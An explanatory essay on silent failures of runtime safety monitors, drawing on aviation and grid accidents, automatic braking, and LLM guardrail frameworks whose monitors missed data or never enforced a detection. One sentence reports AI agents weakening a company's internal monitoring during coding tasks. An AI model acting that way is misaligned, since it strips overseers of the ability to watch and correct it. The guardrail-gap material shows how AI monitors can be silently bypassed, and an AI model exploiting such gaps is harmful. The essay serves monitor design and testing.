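# Silent failure of runtime safety monitors and how to test the absence of alerts

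## Runtime monitors and what their silence tells you

A runtime monitor checks a system in operation and raises an alert, or triggers a safer mode of control, when it detects danger. Lifts, aircraft and cars all have such monitors. Most of the time a monitor gives no alert, and the people who rely on it take this as a sign of safety. They are usually right, but they are wrong if the monitor has stopped working or does not detect the danger at hand. Both are silent failures, meaning that they produce no signal.

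Silent failures matter more as learned controllers spread. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Engineers can't check its rules for mistakes by reading them, because nobody wrote them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, give several reasons to distrust neural networks. A network can go wrong on an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike its training data. An attacker can alter an image too slightly for people to notice and still cause a confident wrong answer. A single answer may also come very late, because the software and chips that run neural networks are designed for good average speed. Nesti and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the network as untrustworthy from the outset and build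 the system's safety outside it.

The alternative would be to prove the network itself safe. Commercial aviation requires evidence that catastrophic failures are rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) argue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the complexity of learned controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees. A monitor is easier to verify because it handles only safety, not the controller's other goals. Verifying it does not get harder as the network grows, and engineers need not repeat the verification each time they retrain the network. Carmakers have begun to sell cars with this design. NVIDIA describes its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI system for the core driving, with a parallel classical safety system.

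### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design has an untrusted controller, a monitor, a switch, and a fallback, which is a simpler, better-verified controller or a safe action that takes over after an alert. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, and it is the best-known form of runtime assurance. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described an early version that did not involve machine learning. Factories were keeping outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production, and the design was meant to let them install new modules in a running plant even if those modules contained errors.

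Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later explained the principle with an example in which engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can prove nothing about a fast one. They let the fast program run under a timer, allow it only to rearrange the items of the list, and then check in one pass that the items are in order. If the fast program is late or the check fails, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combined system therefore sorts correctly whatever the fast program does. Here, silence from a working checker proves that the answer is correct, because the check covers everything that could be wrong with the answer.

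Control of a physical machine rarely allows such a complete check, because often nobody can determine whether a given steering command is correct. Sha's monitor instead rejects a command if the resulting state might lie outside the region in which the system stays stable; "otherwise we give it the benefit of doubt". The Boeing 777 uses a similar approach. Its complex modern flight controller should keep the aircraft within limits that an older, simpler controller, based on the control laws of the 747, could handle.

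*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the learned controller's authority over the physical system as conditional on the runtime assurance mechanism. In the basic design, though, the controller has that authority by default and loses it only when the monitor raises an alert. This makes silent failure dangerous, because if the monitor stops working, the controller stays in charge and no alert will remove it.

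Later work has given the monitor more to do. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional form, the fallback stays in control permanently once it has taken over. Its version can return control to the neural network. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module can likewise switch to the fallback and switch back when the system is safe and stable. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the fallback is safe. These changes make the system more useful, but they also make its safety depend more on the check running and being right.

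### One signal, from sensor to brake

In this example, a neural network drives a car through town, and an automatic braking monitor guards against the network's errors. The monitor's fallback is a simple program that brakes hard in a straight line. Cars with human drivers already use braking systems of this type, and a US rule of May 2024 requires them on all new light vehicles (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024).

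The monitor's rule can come from school physics. A car moving at speed v, d metres from an obstacle, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a, can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2ad. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a car heading for a wall, and use it to distinguish safe states from states in which no harm has happened yet. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A demand, meaning a situation in which the monitor should alert, must therefore begin while the car can still stop in time.

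At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and with brakes that take off 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. Allow 0.3 seconds for computing and for the brakes to bite, and it needs another 6. So the alert is due when a stopped lorry is 31 metres ahead. For the car to stop in time, five links have to hold:

- The sensor, here a radar, has to pick up the lorry. A radar behind a layer of mud may return nothing, which is also what it returns on an empty road.
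- The estimate turns the radar signal into a distance and a closing speed. If it is half a second old, the lorry is 10 metres nearer than the monitor's figures have it.
- The decision rule compares those figures with the stopping distance.
- The alert has to reach the switch, and the switch has to take the brakes away from the neural network.
- The response, full braking, has to be strong enough and has to be the right thing to do.

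The estimate deserves the most suspicion, because its errors carry into every later link. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, observe that typical safety monitors are thresholds with a fixed margin, which do not account for noisy or missing inputs. The machine never has the true distance to an obstacle, only what its sensors and perception software provide. Sha and colleagues stated in 1995 that they assumed the plant's state was observable, and the assumption has persisted. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, reports that every statement of the safety guarantee he knows of assumes either that the monitor works from the true state or that its errors are random and bounded. Neither assumption holds when there is mud on a radar.

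The last link can fail even when all the others work. Suppose rain has halved the car's deceleration to 4 metres per second every second. The alert comes at 31 metres, as designed. The car covers 6 metres before the brakes engage, then slows only from 20 to about 14 metres per second over the remaining 25, so it hits the lorry at roughly 50 km/h. Stopping is not always the safe response, either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles that run on learned models, notes that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load.

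It therefore helps to define the monitor's success by the outcome. Coverage is the share of demands on which the monitor detects the danger and the response prevents the harm. The crash in the rain lowers coverage even though the monitor raised an alert.

If the connector between the monitor and the brakes works loose and nothing on the dashboard changes, the system has a latent failure, a fault that stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. The fault's exposure time is the longest it can persist before a test would find it, which is a year if the only test is the annual service. A self-check is an automatic test that the monitor, or a device watching it, runs during operation. It could cut the exposure time to a fraction of a second, for instance by sending a message across the connector and waiting for the reply. A proof test is a periodic test for the latent failures that self-checks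 do not find, such as a mechanic driving the car at a foam obstacle once a year to see whether it brakes.

### Four outcomes, two of them silent

At any moment there either is a demand or there is none, and the monitor either alerts or does not.

| | Demand: lorry in the way | No demand: clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Correct alert | False alarm |
| No alert, or one too late to help | Missed alert | Correct silence |

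Hobbs and colleagues set out the same four cases for aircraft collision avoidance. They also describe a correct alert that was impossible to miss. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A false alarm is just as noticeable, because passengers feel the car brake hard on an empty street.

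Correct silence and a missed alert look the same at the time. If the radar fails to detect a lorry 25 metres away, the passenger sees no alert on the dashboard, just as on a clear road. Only later events can reveal the difference, and sometimes none do. If the neural network happens to brake by itself, or the lorry pulls away, the journey is recorded as one on which the monitor was correctly silent.

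Designers also keep monitors silent on purpose to avoid false alarms. While the F-16 system was being developed, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and they required the system not to act if a supporting subsystem had failed. In 1995, researchers studied how late an alert could come by having pilots dive at the ground and start to recover when they reached their limit of comfort. Based on the results, they chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds and counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less time than that to spare. Silence therefore means at most that the last moment for a recovery has not yet come.

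When a monitor stays silent despite a danger, it is either not working (dead, disconnected or switched off) or working but not detecting that danger. The two failures need different remedies, since better detection software won't fix a loose connector. The distinction also matters when calculating how much reassurance silence can give.

### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, answers this once there are figures to put in. The ones below are round numbers for illustration and describe no actual car. Let p be the chance of danger in a given hour, f the chance of a false alarm in an hour without danger, and m the chance that a working monitor misses a danger. Then, if the monitor is certainly working,

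P(danger | silence) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

If 1% of driving hours are dangerous, and the monitor misses 1% of those and raises false alarms in 1% of harmless hours, then a million hours of driving include 10,000 dangerous hours, of which the monitor misses 100. It also stays silent in 980,100 of the 990,000 harmless hours. So 100 of the 980,200 silent hours are dangerous, or about 0.01%. This is almost a hundred times lower than the 1% rate across all hours.

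A dead monitor is silent whether or not there is danger, so a 5% chance that the monitor is dead means that 500 of the 10,000 dangerous hours pass without an alert. A working monitor misses 95 of the remaining 9,500. That makes 595 silent dangerous hours instead of 100, and about five in six of them come from the dead monitor. The chance of danger after silence rises to about 0.06%, six times what it was.

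The same 5% chance that the monitor is dead matters much less when the monitor is poorer. At a miss rate of 10%, a monitor known to be working leaves 1,000 silent dangerous hours, and the 5% chance that it is dead raises the expected number to 1,450, or 1.45 times as many. In general, if q is the chance that the monitor is dead and m is its miss rate when working, the possibility that it is dead multiplies the danger left after silence by roughly 1 − q + q/m. This factor grows as m falls, so the chance that the monitor is dead matters more for better monitors.

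| Miss rate when working | Danger after silence, monitor certainly working | Danger after silence, 5% chance that it is dead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 1.45 |
| 1% | 0.010% | 0.061% | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010% | 0.052% | 51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.051% | no finite ratio |

The third column stops falling at about 0.05%. Even cutting the monitor's miss rate from 1% to zero would only lower the figure from 0.061% to 0.051%. Cutting the chance of a dead monitor from 5% to 1%, without changing the detection software, would lower it to 0.02%.

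All of this assumes that the monitor is no more likely to have failed in a dangerous hour than in a harmless one. That is optimistic, because the snow that makes a road slippery can also cover the radar. When that happens, silence is weaker evidence of safety than the table shows.

Silence is also weak evidence that the monitor itself has failed. A dead monitor never raises an alert, while a working one with a 1% false-alarm rate per hour has only about a 37% chance of staying quiet through 100 harmless hours, if its false alarms are independent. After 100 such hours without an alert, the chance that the monitor has been dead throughout rises from 5% to almost 13%. An occasional false alarm shows that the monitor is working. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the same 100 quiet hours would raise the 5% only to 5.05%, so users would need another way to check whether the monitor still works.

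## Monitors that are dead, disconnected or switched off

Accident investigations show that a monitor can lose power, input, computing time or permission to act without anyone noticing. In most of the cases below, investigators could tell which of these the monitor had lost, but less often why or how long it had been missing.

### A missing signal: Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid without extending its flaps and slats, the movable wing parts that an airliner needs to fly at take-off speed. It stalled immediately, and 154 of the 172 people on board died. The pilots had missed the flaps in several checklists. The aircraft had a monitor for this mistake, a take-off warning that should have sounded when the pilots pushed the throttles forward, but it did not sound.

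The take-off warning must not sound in flight, so it works only when it receives a signal that the aircraft is on the ground. Switches in the nose gear close when the aircraft's weight compresses the leg, and they energise relays, which are electrically driven switches. One relay, R2-5, passes the ground signal to the warning. If the signal doesn't arrive, the warning stays off, as it would in the air, and nothing in the cockpit indicates this. R2-5 also controls an air-temperature probe's heater, which should run only in flight. In the three days up to the accident, the probe overheated on the ground six times. The last time, the crew turned back from the runway with the probe at 104 °C. Mechanics treated the problem as a heater fault, and neither they nor the pilots knew that the heater and the warning shared a relay.

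Spain's accident investigation commission examined at length whether the relay had stuck and silenced the warning, but could not confirm it in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*. Two contacts in the recovered relay had at some point fused and then separated, which explains the hot probe. But when the investigators clamped those contacts together, the contacts for the take-off warning still worked. A dead coil or a lost power supply would have disabled both functions. However, the coil worked in tests, and the left engine had idled at the correct speed for the ground, which requires power that passes through R2-5.

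The cockpit recording helped to rule out another explanation, that the take-off warning had lost power. The synthetic voice calling "stall" had an echo because two modules were playing it slightly out of step through two loudspeakers, and one of those modules shared its power supply with the take-off warning. The wiring and the throttle switches remained possible causes, but impact and fire had destroyed too much of them to test.

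Nobody knows when the warning failed. Spanair's crews tested it before the first flight of the day, and this aircraft had left Barcelona at 08:55. If the warning passed a test that morning, it failed not much more than six hours before the aircraft crashed at 14:24. A test before each flight might have found the fault. The manufacturer had recommended one by telex in 1987, after another MD-82 crashed at Detroit with its flaps retracted and no power reaching the warning. But the manufacturer's operations manual specified the test before the first flight of the day and on "through flights", a term that it did not define. In October 2008, European regulators made the test compulsory before every flight, though the warning can still fail between the test and take-off.

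The hot probe was a clue that nobody had been trained to recognize. Boeing had collected 90 valid reports of probes heating on the ground between 2000 and 2008, and in 72 of them the fault was in relay R2-5. During the investigation, a team in Washington disconnected that relay's power on a similar aircraft, set the wings incorrectly and advanced the throttles. No alarm sounded, and the only abnormal reading was a high probe temperature.

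CIAIAC traced the weakness to the way regulators had classified the warning. Because they considered it a non-essential back-up for the crew, the design didn't need a second channel or an indicator that the warning had failed. The rules also forbade an airliner to depart with the warning out of order, but pilots can't obey that rule if they can't tell whether the warning works. The commission recommended that future designs either survive any single failure or give the crew a clear warning when the system fails.

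### Stale data and a stalled program: the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread from Ohio through eight US states and into Canada. FirstEnergy, the utility at its centre, relied on a program that alerted its control-room staff to events on the grid with visible and audible signals, as IT World Canada reported. The program stalled shortly after 14:14, and nothing on the operators' screens showed that the alarms had stopped. Operators treat a lack of alarms as a sign that nothing on the grid has changed. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the first evidence that a control-room operator recognised the problem dates from 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the program stalled. By then three of the company's main transmission lines had failed.

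The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the cause, a bug in an energy management system compiled from four million lines of C code. Two processes could write to the same data at once, and when they did, the alarm program went into an endless loop. Unprocessed events then piled up until the main server failed. The backup server took over with the alarm program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the servers and saw them running, but did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

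FirstEnergy had no periodic diagnostic for its alarm program. A server can keep running while the alarm program on it is stuck, so testing the server reveals little about the alarms. Sending a test event through to the operators' screens would have exposed the stall. So would a heartbeat, a regular signal from the alarm program whose absence triggers a separate alarm.

The regional grid coordinator, Midwest ISO, had a different failure on the same afternoon. One of its programs estimated the state of the grid every few minutes, and a second program used the estimates to check whether the grid would survive the loss of another line. Around midday the estimates went wrong because the first program lacked the current status of a line in Indiana. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, corrected the problem and forgot to turn the runs back on, and nobody noticed for more than an hour.

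How much the dead alarms contributed is a matter of judgement. The task force's interim report said only that the software failure "may have contributed significantly". Its final report put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees near its lines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators thought the company could have stopped the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* also noted that employees did not know their line-monitoring software had stopped. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the grid's reliability council, objected to calling the alarm program a cause and attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This is a fair account of responsibility,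 but the operators who had to make those decisions were working without alarms and did not know it.

### A wrong configuration: the Boeing 737 MAX

An alert can be missing even when nothing has broken. The Boeing 737 MAX has two vanes on its nose that measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing intended every aircraft to display a message, AOA DISAGREE, when the two measurements differed by a set amount for several seconds. But its supplier's software tied the message to an optional gauge that shows pilots the angle of attack. The message could not appear on aircraft without the gauge, which made up more than 80% of the fleet.

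A test on an aircraft with the optional gauge would have passed, and a self-check would have shown the software running as written. Someone could find the error only by feeding two different angles into an aircraft without the gauge and checking whether the message appeared.

Boeing's engineers discovered the problem in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the company's response in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and postponed the fix to a software update planned for 2020. It told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, until after Lion Air flight 610 had crashed in October 2018 with 189 people on board, well over a year after its engineers found the problem.

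On the Lion Air aircraft, one vane read about 21 degrees too high, and flight-control software that relied on this vane alone repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesia's accident investigators counted the missing alert among the contributing factors. The aircraft had flown with the same faulty vane the day before, and an alert on that flight could have led the mechanics to it. It is much harder to say whether the alert would have saved flight 610 once it was in the air, because it would have shown the pilots that two sensors disagreed but not that software was acting on the wrong one.

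### Switched off on purpose: Guam

Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from Guam's airport on the night of 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The captain had let the Boeing 747 descend too early. Guam had a ground-based monitor called the minimum safe altitude warning, which tracks aircraft on radar and alerts air traffic controllers when one is too low, so that they can radio the pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) that the Federal Aviation Administration had disabled the monitor almost completely.

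The warning originally covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers found that it raised too many nuisance alerts, and the FAA approved software that suppressed every alert within 54 miles. This left a ring one mile wide, which was less than 4% of the original area and far from any aircraft about to land. The change, which the FAA meant to be temporary, took effect in February 1995 and was still in force two and a half years later, when flight 801 arrived. When the board asked for the specific reasons behind the change, the FAA could not give them.

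Pilots had no indication of this failure, but FAA inspectors recorded it in July 1995 as an "informational" item, which required nobody to act. New software in April 1996 contained the same restriction, and inspectors did not mention it at the next inspection, in April 1997. A simple test, running a simulated low approach through the software and checking for an alert, would have shown the consequence. Investigators did this after the crash and found that, with the original settings, the alert came 64 seconds before impact.

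The board concluded that 64 seconds would have been enough. But the alert would have appeared in the approach control room, while the pilots were talking to the airport tower, which had no working radar display. The approach controller would have had to notice it and call the tower, which would then have had to warn the crew. A second, cruder altitude monitor on another radar screen did raise a visual alert six seconds before the crash and kept it up for at least 23 seconds afterwards. The controller, who should still have been following the flight, did not see it.

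Alert delivery remained a problem after the accident. In September 1999 an FAA representative told the board that the tower was now receiving audible altitude alerts. Two weeks later another official explained that it was not. The equipment was in place, but the tower would receive an alert only if the approach controllers transferred responsibility for the aircraft's entry on the radar system, and they never did. The FAA changed the settings on 24 October 1999, more than two years after the crash.

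A failure flag, a small monitor inside an instrument, may also have misled the pilots. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to Guam's runway was out of service, and the receiver should have shown a flag to indicate this. On the cockpit recording, the flight engineer asks whether the beam is working, the captain says it is, and the first officer objects that it isn't usable. Tests by Korean Air and the Korean regulator showed that a stray radio signal could hide the flag and bring the needle close to the centre, as if the aircraft were on course. The previous afternoon, another airliner's crew saw a centred needle and no flag at Guam, but didn't report it because they knew the beam was off. The evidence doesn't show how often the flag disappeared on flight 801, or for how long.

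### Monitors that run without the evidence

A monitor for a large language model may be a filter that checks the user's requests, the model's output or the tools it tries to use. The filter receives this data in whatever format a software framework uses, and frameworks change often. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 cases in which a framework kept running while safety-relevant information failed to reach the monitor, or the monitor's finding failed to reach the point of decision.

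In one case, a detector in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for putting such filters around a model, searched the model's output for forbidden patterns, found one and returned a positive result. The framework still let the output through, because no code turned the positive result into a block. A better detector would not have helped, because the fault was in the connection, as with the loose connector between the monitor and the brakes in the car example.

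Liao started from public records of software repairs, including 195 code changes and issue reports found by searching for terms related to monitors and failures. For each promising repair, Liao compared the versions just before and after it. The test used a canary, a harmless marker that the monitor should catch, such as the name of a banned tool or a fake password. Liao placed the canary only in the part of the framework that the repair had changed, because if it appeared in every field of a message, the monitor could detect it in an old field and pass the test while still missing it in the new one. Liao then recorded whether the monitor detected the canary and, where the monitor controlled an action, whether the action followed.

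A case counted only if there was evidence that the developers had intended the monitor to cover this or equivalent information, and if the old version missed the marker while the repaired version handled it correctly. Crashes and versions that blocked everything in unclear cases did not count, because these failures are not silent. The 18 cases come from 11 groups of projects and fall into four families.

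| Family | What the monitor's designers took for granted | Cases | How the canary tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The information is attached to the object that the monitor reads | 5 | Attach the marker only to the new object |
| Adapter | A positive detection leads to an action | 5 | Force a positive detection and look for the action |
| Authority | When two fields describe one event, the monitor reads the one that counts | 4 | Make the two fields disagree |
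| Surface | The monitor's check covers every kind of input | 4 | Put the marker only in the new kind of input |

In 14 of the 18 cases the failure affected enforcement. For example, the faulty version let through content that the repaired version blocked, or ran a tool that should have waited for human approval. In five cases that Liao examined more closely, the usual functional tests passed on the faulty version. Checking only whether the monitor had seen the marker would also have missed the failure in two of the five, including NeMo, because the monitor had seen the marker but nothing happened next.

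The study does not measure how often such failures occur. Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce and gave the same result every time. Someone had already repaired each one, so the collection can't include failures that nobody has noticed. Two smaller checks suggest that confirmed cases are a small minority of code changes. A random batch of 55 changes contained none, and a later review of 300 recent changes, under rules fixed in advance, produced one, with three candidates still unresolved. These figures count repairs rather than faults, so they can't give a failure rate for monitors in use.

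None of the 18 cases shows a monitor that once worked and later broke, because the comparison includes a faulty version and a repaired version but no earlier working one. In eight cases, the framework had gained a new kind of input that the monitor did not yet cover, which is more a gap in coverage than a breakdown. An operator whose monitor ignores a new message format is still exposed, whether or not the monitor ever worked.

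Sometimes the monitored system itself damages the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Why nobody notices

People could still catch a dead monitor if they were suspicious of its silence. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer distinguished two habits that are both called "trust". Compliance is acting when an alert comes, while reliance is carrying on without extra checks when none comes. His experiment varied how informative a warning was and how close it was to the other information people needed for their decision.

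There is a mathematical reason to keep the two apart. If a monitor has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, an alert multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − m)/f, and silence multiplies them by m/(1 − f). When both rates are small, the value of an alert depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, and the value of silence almost entirely on the miss rate. If both rates are 1%, an alert multiplies the odds of danger by 99 and silence divides them by 99.

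A 5% chance that such a monitor is dead makes danger about six times as likely after silence, as calculated earlier. An alert still raises the odds of danger 99-fold, because only a working monitor can produce one. A user who judges the monitor by its alerts will therefore find it as reliable as before.

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) tested how people react to false alarms and missed failures. In two experiments, 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched for system failures with the help of an automatic alert. When an unreliable alert tended to give false alarms, participants dealt less well with the system failures, which suggests that false alarms reduce compliance with the alert. When it tended to miss failures, participants did worse on their other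 tasks. This fits the idea that they were spending attention on checking the gauges themselves, and suggests that misses reduce reliance on the alert.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) reports a later experiment in which 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automatic aid. Misses again seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did. People who hear too many false alarms apparently start to doubt the whole device, even when it is silent.

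In these experiments, though, errors were frequent enough for participants to learn from them within a session. Users of a real safety monitor rarely get that chance. They can notice a missed alert only when something happens that should have triggered one, so a pilot who always sets the flaps can fly for years without learning that the take-off warning is dead. *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* (Meyer and Bitan, 2002) adds that skilled operators correct most problems before a warning is due, so a larger share of the warnings they do receive are false. Their experience therefore gives them reasons to doubt the alerts they get, but almost no reason to suspect that a silent monitor has missed something.

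People can over-trust human monitors in the same way. After flight 801 crashed in Guam, the NTSB worried that a pilot flying an approach may take the other pilot's silence as confirmation that everything is in order. The first officer did not object when the captain descended below two successive minimum altitudes, and he did not call for abandoning the landing until six seconds before impact.

Nuisance alarms give people a reason to turn a monitor off. Even while it stays on, people respond to it less often. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. At Guam, the FAA removed the alerts altogether. This was not irrational from the controllers' point of view, since each false alert distracted them and the danger it guarded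 against was rare. Even after the FAA restored the warning and adjusted it to reduce false alerts, controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

People who disable a warning informally may leave no record. Investigators of the 1987 Detroit accident traced the take-off warning's loss of power to a circuit breaker, but could not determine whether the breaker had failed or someone had opened it.

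## Monitors that run but miss the danger

A monitor that has power, input and its alerts enabled can still give no alert when the danger it is meant to detect occurs. It passes its self-checks, and a technician who inspects it finds nothing to repair.

The braking monitor from the car example can fail like this in five ways:

- Its rule may not cover the danger. The monitor compares the car's stopping distance with the distance to whatever is straight ahead, so it does not react to a cyclist about to cross from the side.
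- Its input may lack the information that would reveal the danger. Where a flood has washed the road away, there is no object for the radar to detect, so the road seems clear.
- Its score, the number it computes to judge the situation, may not separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. A child and a drifting plastic sheet might both return a weak echo.
- Its threshold may be too high. If the designers require a strong echo so that the car doesn't brake for plastic sheets, it won't brake for the child either.
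- Its alert may come too late. The alert for the stopped lorry was due at 31 metres. If it comes at 25, the car covers 6 metres before the brakes bite and hits the lorry at about 35 km/h, although the alert was only 0.3 seconds late.

An engineer can look for some of these gaps by reading the rule's derivation when the rule is as simple as a stopping distance. A learned monitor has no derivation to read, so engineers can find its gaps only by measuring its performance.

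### A pedestrian labelled as a statue

A monitor with a written rule can depend on a learned component for its input, as *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) shows. The paper tests its method, FAME, in a driving simulator on YOLOv4, a neural network that finds objects in camera images and gives each one a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the video frames.

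They expressed the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. One of their simpler formulas is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8)).

G stands for "always", ∧ for "and", ⇒ for "implies", and F[0, 0.1] for "at some moment in the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever a pedestrian is closer than 30 metres, the confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Software can turn such a formula into a monitor automatically. The monitor in the experiment used less than 0.1% as much processor time as YOLOv4.

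In 100 runs under ordinary conditions, the monitor raised no false alarms. Yang and Wang then made 100 harder runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network silently broke the requirement in 31 of them, and the monitor flagged 29 of those. In one, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned into low sun and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged this because a tracked pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area.

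In the two runs that the monitor missed, the network had labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor. That is correct as a description of the software, because the monitor evaluated its rule correctly. The rule applies only if the object is a pedestrian, and the monitor used the network's label to check that. Once the network labelled the person a statue, the condition was false, and in logic an implication with a false condition counts as satisfied.

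Their proposed new rule would forbid the network to label a pedestrian a statue. Checking that rule requires the true identity of each object, which is available in a simulator but not in a car on the road. A car with a reliable source of that information would hardly need the network's label. So the monitor lacked information as well as a rule, and a better formula over the same labels can't supply the missing information. Engineers could add a second sensor, or a rule that treats any "statue" that moves or stands in a traffic lane as a person. Such a rule would catch some mislabelled pedestrians, but not one standing still at the kerb.

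The pedestrian is in the same danger whether the fault lies in the rule, the input or the code. In both runs an alert was needed and none came, so both are missed alerts, and Yang and Wang count them as such in their detection rate of 93.5%.

That rate is weaker evidence about danger in general than it seems. Yang and Wang logged a failure when the network's output broke the requirement, which is almost the same test the monitor uses. Dangers outside the requirement, such as an undetected cyclist, could not appear among the 31 failures. The rule also has nothing to check when the network never detects a pedestrian, whereas the network had detected the one it later lost in the glare. Two misses in 31 runs are compatible with a true miss rate between about 1% and 21%. The absence of false alarms comes from the ordinary runs, so it does not show how often the monitor would brake needlessly in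 fog, where the network's confidence is less steady.

### How learned monitors compute a score

A robot can fail to fold a towel in too many ways to write a rule for each. For such tasks, researchers use monitors that alert when a score crosses a threshold. Researchers either derive the score from the learned controller or train it on the controller's data.

A confidence score is computed from the controller's own output. A network that chooses among options gives each one a probability p, and a common score is −log p for the chosen option. This is zero at p = 1 and rises as p falls, reaching 0.69 at p = 0.5. Another common score is entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability evenly over many options. Both scores take almost no computation, but they measure how concentrated the network's probability is, and a network can give a high probability to a wrong answer, as with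 the statue.

A method that takes more compute has the controller plan its next actions many times and measures how much the plans differ. They should differ more when the controller is uncertain what to do. The method misses a mistake that the controller repeats in every plan.

An out-of-distribution detector compares the current input with the training data. The simplest version converts each camera image into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the lists for stored examples. Random network distillation works without stored examples. Engineers create a network with fixed random settings, then train a second network to imitate its output on data from successful runs. The two outputs are close on similar inputs and usually further apart on others, so the difference between them measures how unfamiliar an input is.

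In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduce another score of this type, called logpZO. They train a network to turn the robot's observations, camera images combined with joint positions, into random noise with a bell-curve distribution around zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up farther from zero than familiar ones, which should end up near where such noise usually falls. The score is the squared distance of the transformed observation Z from zero, ‖Z‖².

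A failure predictor learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that control a robot according to camera images and written instructions. At each time step t, the predictor takes a list of numbers e_t from the last internal layer of the robot's network. A small network g turns the list into a single number, and the function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The simpler of the two versions adds up the results so far:

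s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

Training pushes this sum up on failed runs and down on successful ones. It requires only a success or failure label for each run, not the time when the run went wrong. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond.

### Why a familiar input can still produce a wrong action

Out-of-distribution detection became a popular basis for monitors because it requires no examples of failure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued that monitors should instead aim to catch the network's errors, since a network can misclassify a familiar input and correctly classify an unfamiliar one. In their image classification experiments, a monitor that recognised unfamiliar images very well could give a false impression of safety. Ranking monitors by that ability also failed to identify those best at catching errors.

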